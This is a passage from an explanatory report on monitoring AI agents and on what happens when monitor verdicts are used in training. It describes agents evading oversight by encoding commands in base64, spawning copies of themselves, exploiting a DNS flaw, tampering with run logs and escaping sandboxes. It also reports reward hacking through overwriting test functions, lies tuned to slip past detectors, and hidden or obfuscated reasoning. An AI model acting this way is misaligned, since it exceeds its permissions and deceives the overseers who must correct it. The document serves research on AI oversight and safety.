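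Scoring every token also creates many chances for a false alarm. If a probe wrongly fires on one token in a million and its errors are independent, about 9.5% of harmless runs of 100,000 tokens will trigger at least one false alarm. Real errors probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower that share, but even a probe this accurate could send too many runs to human reviewers if nothing checked its alerts first.

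### What OpenAI found in its own coding agents

Before it built the staged system, OpenAI monitored the coding agents its staff use with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. The monitor read everything an agent saw, did and wrote in its reasoning, and it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The rest came mostly from bespoke or local setups, so the unmonitored traffic wasn't a random sample of the company's work. The more severe cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

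SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor processed tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests of the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can read. Keeping the number that low requires a very low rate of false alarms. With 20 million runs, a monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless run in 1,000 would produce about 130 false alerts a day. As with critics, most alerts would be false if bad runs were rare. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start dismissing them out of habit, much as Claude Code users came to approve nearly every permission request.

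The monitor caught agents encoding commands in base64, which disguises the text, to get around monitoring. It also caught them calling other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI concluded that its models could be too eager to work around restrictions to achieve the user's goal, and said it had found no motive beyond the task.

Intent can be hard to infer even from a complete record. In one case found by a monitor, an automated process asked an agent for the time hundreds of times. The agent eventually replied with text written as if from the user, including a demand to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to manipulate the user. Some readers of the transcript thought the agent was trying to make the prompts stop, but the transcript wasn't enough to confirm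 either explanation.

The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported on their own, and found others that they hadn't. This is encouraging, but catching what employees reported is an easy test because they tend to report obvious problems. The absence of top-level alerts also doesn't put an upper limit on how much severe misbehaviour occurs unless OpenAI knows how often the monitor would miss it. OpenAI has since added tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits of current traffic.

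### How long it takes to stop a run

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any of the company's research workloads. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if Control Room itself fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents the system as part of the company's wider safeguards, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 covers in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Control Room acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The 35-second delay comes from temporarily stored permissions to run a model, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

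Those 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of when its monitoring first flags a concern, and the teams then have up to 30 minutes to clear it. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take about 360 actions in that hour.

An incident on 20 September 2026 took longer to stop. During a training task that involved searching for information, a research agent exploited a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. Most of the delay came after the review began. A 35-second halt would shorten such a delay only if the time went into carrying out the decision to stop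 rather than making it.

The alert was still useful after the event because it revealed a gap that ordinary network controls could close. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, then blocked the route in two independent layers.

SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that lower latency might allow OpenAI's coding monitor to check actions before they run. The monitor would then act as a gate and face the same tradeoff as a classifier.

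### Written reasoning as evidence of intent

Written reasoning is good evidence only if a model needs to write down its important thoughts and can't easily choose what to leave out. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended investing in monitoring this reasoning but warned that the opportunity might be fragile. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported in March 2026 that leading models had little control over their written reasoning. At least one model was an exception. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored very highly on the test of this ability, but that the test didn't exist when Google released the model.

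Both conditions are now weakening. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) examined a measurable proxy for each: how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, and how well it controls the reasoning it writes. Models solved problems better without written reasoning after some changes in architecture and when the base model had lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. At a perplexity of ten, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

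Developers can't avoid this problem just by giving up some unusual technique, because lower perplexity is one of the main things they want from pretraining. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence of the link and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and controlling the text on request is different from hiding something unprompted.

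The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that monitors rely on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 gives the main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

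AISI used mathematics problems to test silent reasoning. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had solved problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

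Another experiment tested a monitor that had access only to models' actions. Researchers told the models to escape from simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of the runs where it made an attempt, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The result is a poor estimate of risk in everyday use, but it suggests that developers can't make up for weaker evidence from reasoning just by monitoring actions.

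A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the model conceals nothing. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through the software they used. In replications, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A monitor that took the written reasoning at face value could mistake a serious violation for an honest misunderstanding. AISI now monitors its evaluations in real time (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

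For overeager actions, the weakest inference is the one drawn from finding no sign of overreach in the agent's reasoning. Suppose 10% of suspicious deletions are knowing overreaches, and 80% of those leave a clear sign in the reasoning, while innocent deletions never do. If a monitor finds no sign, the chance of a knowing overreach falls from 10% to 2.2%. If only 30% leave a sign, it falls only to 7.2%. A capable model may not need to write about deleting a branch at all, because doing so takes one short command and little thought.

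According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal workloads, but that their written reasoning remained transparent in those cases. AISI still considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding a model's written reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output, which is how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. This remedy doesn't require training against a monitor. The researchers first made the reasoning of three models less informative, and after training with the reward, it became easier to monitor in all three. This is promising, but reasoning can predict an action well without revealing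 whether the agent believed the user had authorised it.

### Incidents that surface months later

A monitor can also miss an incident because nobody ran it on the relevant logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In the exercises, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

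Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It used an AI agent because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August, while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and then found the fourth case, which dated from January 2026.

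For more than six months, Anthropic could not use that case to warn the affected organisation or correct the fault. All four incidents came from exercises built by the same partner, so an alert in January might have led the company to inspect the others sooner. Late detection can therefore allow further harm, because the conditions that caused the original harm remain in place for later runs.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Scanning for internet access was much simpler than judging intent, but this kind of scan can't find an overreach that leaves no sign of internet access, such as deleting a colleague's branch on an internal server.

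### Harm that a halt can't undo

How much harm a monitor can prevent depends on when the harm happens. Suppose a bad run does a units of harm at once and b more for every hour it continues, so a ten-hour run does a + 10b units. Stopping it after one hour reduces the total to a + b, which prevents 90% of the continuing harm but none of the immediate harm. A monitor that stops 80% of such runs after one hour prevents 72% of the continuing harm on average.

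A monitor is a good safeguard against an agent that slowly fills a server with faulty data, because most of the harm builds up over time. It helps less when an agent publishes a customer's private records, because much of the harm happens in the first second. Deleted branches fall between the two. A colleague with a copy can restore them if the alert comes soon enough, but nobody can recover work whose only copy was on the server.

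Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones, and distinguishes monitoring after the fact from interventions that block. These distinctions are also useful for ordinary agents. A developer can let an agent edit files under a monitor if version control keeps every earlier state, but require a classifier or a person to approve irreversible actions.

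## What changes when the critic's verdict is used in training

A developer whose monitor has flagged hundreds of bad runs will naturally want to train the planner to stop producing them. Training on the intent model's verdicts changes the planner's weights, so the guarantees for filters no longer hold.

### From a full reward to a discarded attempt

Researchers usually study this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The planner attempts the same task several times. Training makes the attempts with rewards above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

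The intent model's verdict can affect what an attempt earns in several ways. Suppose an attempt at the branch clean-up earns 3 points for a tidy repository, but it deleted remote branches, and the intent model gives it a suspicion score of 0.6 out of 1. The table compares what it earns with what it would earn if its score were 0.4. (All the numbers are invented.)

| How training uses the verdict | Suspicion score of 0.6 | Suspicion score of 0.4 |
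|---|---|---|
| Reward: the planner earns 1 minus the score and nothing else | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Graded penalty: subtract 3 times the score | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Thresholded penalty: subtract 3 if the score is above 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Constraint: subtract the score times a weight that adjusts during training, here 1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Screening: drop the attempt if the score is above 0.5 | No effect on training | 3 |

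With a reward or a graded penalty, the planner gains from every small drop in suspicion, so training reveals the most about how the intent model scores. With a thresholded penalty, the planner gains only when suspicion falls below the threshold. Screening is the training method closest to using the intent model as a filter. The planner gets neither credit nor punishment for a flagged attempt, and it gets nothing extra for a lower suspicion score on an attempt that passes. But a bad attempt that the intent model misses still earns its 3 points, so training makes such attempts more common.

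Constraints of this kind were used earlier in training on human feedback. Safe RLHF (2023) trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. The weight on the harm score rises when the average is above the limit and falls when it is below. Constrained RLHF, from the same year, addresses overoptimisation by ceasing to push a reward model's score up once it reaches the level where it stops tracking quality. A constraint is therefore a penalty that shrinks when the measured average is within the limit. While the weight is above zero, though, the planner can still increase its reward by making its plans look less suspicious.

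### Training that hides the reasoning

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had a language model monitor a planner's written reasoning during training and penalised any reasoning that contained a plan to cheat. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports that the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, November 2026) cites the same experiment as evidence that such penalties can fail to stop the cheating. In the branch case, penalising the sentence "the server ones are stale too" might remove the sentence without preventing the deletion.

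Hiding the planner's reasoning from the monitor may not prevent this problem. Wong and colleagues report that Drori and colleagues (2026) found signs of it even with monitors that judge only the planner's outputs. One reason is that a single network produces both the reasoning and the output, so training that changes the output can also change the reasoning.

A mistaken reward can have a similar effect without any monitor. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three language models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. One task set a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. Another asked the model to judge two equally good responses but rewarded it for preferring the one from Google's Gemini. A third asked for correct code but rewarded code that passed only some of the tests. The models broke the instructions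 in 87% of their answers, compared with 5% for the same models trained on a correct reward.

A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of these violations. On the word-limit task, models reasoned mainly about staying within the limit, then produced answers up to three times too long. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained something that predicted the violation. So a planner trained on an intent model that overrates thoroughness might delete the server branches while writing only about local ones. The intent model's error would then cause the overreach and weaken the evidence a monitor needs to detect it.

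Yan and Hewitt partly repaired this. They gave another language model a sample of attempts with their rewards and asked it what the reward seemed to favour. They then repeated the training with that description in half of the prompts, using a method that taught the planner to mention the description even when the prompt left it out. The monitor now flagged 85% of violations, though the planners still committed them in 79% of their answers. The monitor also raised more false alarms about some correctly trained models. The descriptions may be useful on their own. For example, one stated that the reward "favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality", which is enough for a developer to correct the reward.

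### When a lie detector produces honesty

Training with a detector can make a model honest instead of teaching it concealment, and Cundy and Gleave looked for the conditions under which this happens. Their dataset has about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicts facts in the model's instructions. In one conversation, a finance chief asks whether anything has gone wrong with an app, and the false answer denies an incident that appears in the app's log.

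In one study, researchers simulated labellers who prefer a lie to the truth unless a detector exposes it. The detector was a probe trained on 5% of the examples. The labellers scored an undetected lie at 2 points, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1, so by the Bradley-Terry formula they chose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time. The researchers then trained small Llama models on these choices.

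With GRPO, models lied in over 85% of their answers once the detector's catch rate fell below about 70%. If the detector caught a random share t of lies, a lie would score 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, on average, which is less than the truth's 1 point whenever t is above a third. But the detector missed some kinds of lie more than others, and a planner that tries several answers to each question can learn which kinds score highest.

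Training with a better detector produced fewer lies. In one run with a detector that caught 57% of lies, 93% of the trained model's answers were lies, compared with 8% in a run where the detector caught 95%. Direct preference optimisation also greatly reduced lying, to fewer than 25% of answers at realistic catch rates. It learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, so the planner never tests its own lies against the detector. A strong KL penalty also helped when the detector caught about 70% of lies. With a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and at the weakest setting they all followed one odd template.

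Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, training methods with little exploration, a strong KL penalty towards an honest model, and a separate monitor to check for adaptation. The monitor has some chance of working because many of the lies from the 57% run scored just below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers. A stricter threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

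The experiment used a single dataset with no measure of how helpful an answer was. Giving GRPO a more accurate reward model generally increased lying at the same catch rate, so a detector that is good enough for one training setup may not be good enough for a stronger one. The detector read the original model's activations instead of those of the planner being trained, so the planner could evade it only by changing its words.

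### Why accurate monitors failed

Wong and colleagues removed that restriction. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments where it learned to cheat without encouragement in the prompt. They trained each setup ten times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the data. The model wrote no reasoning before its answers, so the monitors could use only the answers or the activations that produced them.

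In the coding environment, an answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, but the model could replace the function that ran the tests. In the medical environment, the model earned 1 point for agreeing with a doctor and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the third environment, the model wrote one-paragraph biographies for a reward that gave detail double weight, and it learned to invent facts.

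The researchers used two kinds of monitor, a probe trained on examples of deception from unrelated tasks and a judge, which was a much larger language model (Qwen3 235B) prompted with a general description of cheating. In the coding environment, each flag subtracted 3 points, but most runs still ended in cheating. The model solved slightly more problems after training against the judge than before training, and slightly fewer after training against the probe.

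A judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work in training. On a fixed set of coding answers, Qwen3 235B was right 85.7% of the time and GLM 5.1, a more capable model, 85.2%. Each caught 67% of the cheats. Yet training against GLM 5.1 led to less cheating, and the resulting planners solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Like reward-model benchmarks, the fixed test did not reveal errors that training brought out.

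Planners trained against the Qwen judge more often surrounded their cheats with explanations and reassuring output, even though the judge's prompt included a warning not to trust explanations. Each of these features was only weakly associated with the judge's mistakes, so no single one accounts for the failure. Letting the judges reason before scoring improved Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

Wong and colleagues simulated monitors whose mistakes were random to separate accuracy from exploitability. They flipped enough correct labels to give 90%, 70% or 50% accuracy. The 90% and 70% monitors did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing cheating and at preserving what the model learned.

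The 90% monitor illustrates the reason. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points, and the monitor takes away 3 of them nine times in ten, which leaves 0.8 on average. The planner solved about 35% of problems at the point where cheating usually spread, so an honest attempt earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3, or 1.55 on average. False alarms reduce that by 0.3 to about 1.25, which is still more than cheating earns. Because the monitor's errors are random, the planner can't raise the 0.8 by changing how it cheats. But a planner that finds a reliable blind spot in a real monitor keeps the full 3.5 points.

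Expected reward doesn't explain everything. By the same calculation, a 70% monitor would make cheating worth 1.4 and trying only 0.65, so it may have looked good mainly because the real monitors did so badly.

The calculation suggests why easier problems helped. Before training, the model solved 20% of the standard problems, so an honest attempt under the 90% monitor earns 0.8, no more than a cheat. It solved 49% of an easier set, which raises the value of an honest attempt to 1.67. With no monitor, every run on the standard set ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easier set, where cheating also began about 70 steps later on average.

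Judges that had no part in training also became less accurate. In three runs that trained against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same answers, accuracy fell by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1. The margins of error are wide with only three runs, and Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might avoid the problem. But a developer who trains against one language model and evaluates with another can't assume that the second is still accurate.

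### Penalties compared with screening

A planner can get past a probe by exploiting mistakes the probe made from the start, or its internal representations can shift so that the same text gets a lower score. Wong and colleagues measured this shift by feeding a trained planner's answers to both that planner and the original model and comparing the probe's scores. In the runs with penalties, planners first exploited existing mistakes. The shift, which a lower reward alone can produce, came later, after cheating was already common, and was concentrated around the layer the probe read.

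The shift disappeared with screening. Flagged answers had no effect on the planner's training, so training did not push it to produce the same answers with lower scores. Some planners still cheated in ways the probe already missed, which is expected because missed cheats kept their full reward. Screening brought no benefit for language-model judges.

Even when the researchers used the correct labels to drop every cheat, four of ten runs still ended in cheating. They had defined a cheat as an answer that replaced the tests and failed the real ones. Some answers replaced the tests but also solved the problem, so they stayed in the training data with a full reward, and the habit of replacing tests spread. A penalty would have discouraged the habit whenever it led to a cheat, but screening only removed those cases. The same could happen if a developer dropped every attempt in which a coding agent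 deleted a colleague's branch, but kept those in which it went onto the server and happened to delete only the user's own branches. The agent could learn that going onto the server is part of a clean-up.

Stronger signals stopped more cheating. Wong and colleagues measured a monitor's dominance as the average size of its penalty relative to the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. The correlation between dominance and the share of runs that went wrong was −0.65. Small or infrequent penalties didn't reduce cheating, because it was still rewarded overall. Greater dominance was also associated with a larger shift in representations, but the correlation was weaker, with an absolute value of 0.24.

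Too strong a penalty caused a different failure. When a graded penalty could reach twice the reward for a correct answer, 40% of runs collapsed into answers that made no attempt at the problem. The penalties almost cancelled the reward for solving it, so the model mainly learned to avoid the monitor. Such collapses were rare overall, occurring in 12 of 670 runs.

In one run, the probe became worse at detecting cheating even though the planner never cheated during training. The probe had a low threshold and at first flagged about 60% of answers, all false alarms. By the end of training, the flags had nearly stopped, which looked like success. But the planner's representations had shifted, and the probe's catch rate on a stored set of known cheats had dropped from 89% to 48%. If the planner had begun to cheat later, the probe would have missed about half of it, and the developer would have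 had no warning from the planner's answers.

A probe trained on cheats from the same environment did better. The researchers built one from three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the probe in place. No run ended in cheating, and the representations didn't shift. With seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the shift was as large as with the original probe. Few developers could afford to train a large model several times to build a monitor for one run.

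Wong and colleagues then applied their findings together in the other two environments, lowering the monitors' thresholds and replacing some hard problems with easier ones. They also used screening with probes and made a more capable model the judge. In the medical environment, this cut cheating by about 22 percentage points with the probe and 23 with the judge, down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, the improved judge removed an 86-point rise in cheating that the original judge had not reduced. The improved probe reduced cheating there by only 9 points, and the easier problems and screening made its result slightly worse.

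These gains came with a loss of accuracy in the biography environment, where 32% of the claims in the final answers were correct with the improved judge, compared with 49% when there was no loophole to exploit. The researchers emphasise that no method fully removed cheating without some loss of performance. They tested one small model with loopholes they already understood, and they didn't test a constraint. Their results support screening when the judge is a probe, but with a language-model judge, the choice of judge and threshold mattered more than switching from penalties to screening.

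### Approval that looks ahead for a planner that doesn't

Another approach keeps approval as the objective but limits how far ahead training lets the planner aim. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so an early step can earn credit for making a later check easier to pass. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. Under their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, the planner learns to choose the action that maximises

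immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful an action will be for the rest of the task. The planner can still follow long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

Suppose the branch agent first labels each branch "active" or "abandoned" and later deletes the abandoned ones. Ordinary training can reinforce a false label on a colleague's branch, because the label makes the later deletion look justified. Under MONA, the later reward does not affect how the planner learns to label branches.

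Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training, using the same rewards for both. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but too easy, so poor code could pass. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but higher on a hidden set of good ones.

In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor because it had learned to convey nationality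 through the tone of the summary. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

The penalty didn't cause the model to hide information about nationality. In one version, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information. They suspect it already tended not to mention nationality before training. As in Yan and Hewitt's experiments, rewarding the final result was enough to make what the model wrote differ from what it did.

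MONA works only if approval is based on a forecast. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on what happened after a frozen copy of a model finished the task, the hidden signals came back, because the planner could now earn approval by influencing the frozen model. They describe a range of options, from an overseer who judges whether a step would help them finish the job to one who watches the full outcome, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studies this range as an open problem. It uses a small grid world from the original paper, in which an agent can block a camera and then collect a reward twice. In the original experiments, the agent was more likely to block the camera when training let it look further ahead.

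A planner trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Christiano's approval-directed agents, which Farquhar and colleagues name as a forerunner, have the same limitation. Their example is a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. They recommend MONA only for future systems whose plans people can't follow, and think better monitoring is enough for current ones. They compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics, and advise against such training when even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable.

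MONA also does not prevent harm done in a single step. One command can delete every branch on a server, and if the intent model wrongly approves that command, MONA reinforces it. The planner still has an incentive to make the current step look better to the overseer than it is.

### Verdicts that reach training indirectly

A developer who decides to keep a monitor out of training can still accidentally train on the evidence the monitor reads. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, lists several cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. In the most recent case, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error exposed far fewer episodes in Opus 4.6's training.

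Korbak, Carroll and Baker restate OpenAI's ongoing commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to its frontier models' written reasoning. OpenAI, too, found that it had graded some of this reasoning by accident. It investigated and concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on how easy the models were to monitor. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, a Redwood reviewer agreed and judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have raised about deploying the models.

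A classifier can also act as a penalty without anyone intending it. If auto mode runs while the planner trains and blocks the remote deletion, that attempt may leave the clean-up unfinished and earn less, while an attempt that gets the same deletion past the classifier earns the full reward. Training then favors wording that passes, just as it would if the developer had subtracted points for blocked actions.

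Using a misalignment detector to choose between finished models is a milder form of training against it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* compares the two to ways of finding a French speaker. Selecting models with a detector is like asking passers-by to translate a phrase, because the first to succeed probably speaks French. Training against the detector is like putting up a poster that offers £1 million to the first person who can say one particular sentence in French, and whoever comes past first will look it up.

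The best-of-n arithmetic partly supports this. If one training run in 1,000 would produce a planner that fools the monitor, keeping the best of 20 independent runs raises the chance of selecting such a planner to at most about 2%. By contrast, a single 400-step run in Wong and colleagues' coding environment gives the monitor 102,400 answers to judge, and each verdict can influence the next answers.

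The advantage shrinks if aligned models are rare. The post concedes that if only 1% of models are aligned and they are just twice as likely as the others to pass the test, selection doesn't help much, because a model that passes still has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. The advantage also shrinks if developers keep changing the prompts, data or rewards until the alerts stop. Each new version then depends on the monitor's verdicts on earlier ones, so the developers are doing by hand the search they kept out of the training algorithm.

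A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many signals that correlate with alignment, so developers can't keep all of them out. They have to choose which to train on and which to hold in reserve, and the reserved signals determine how well they can measure alignment afterwards. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes this kind of split by training planners against one judge, choosing checkpoints by their reward on held-out examples, and using three other monitors only for the final evaluation. Wong and colleagues' results suggest that the reserve should also include a different kind of check, such as people reading a random sample of runs, because language-model judges can miss the same problems.
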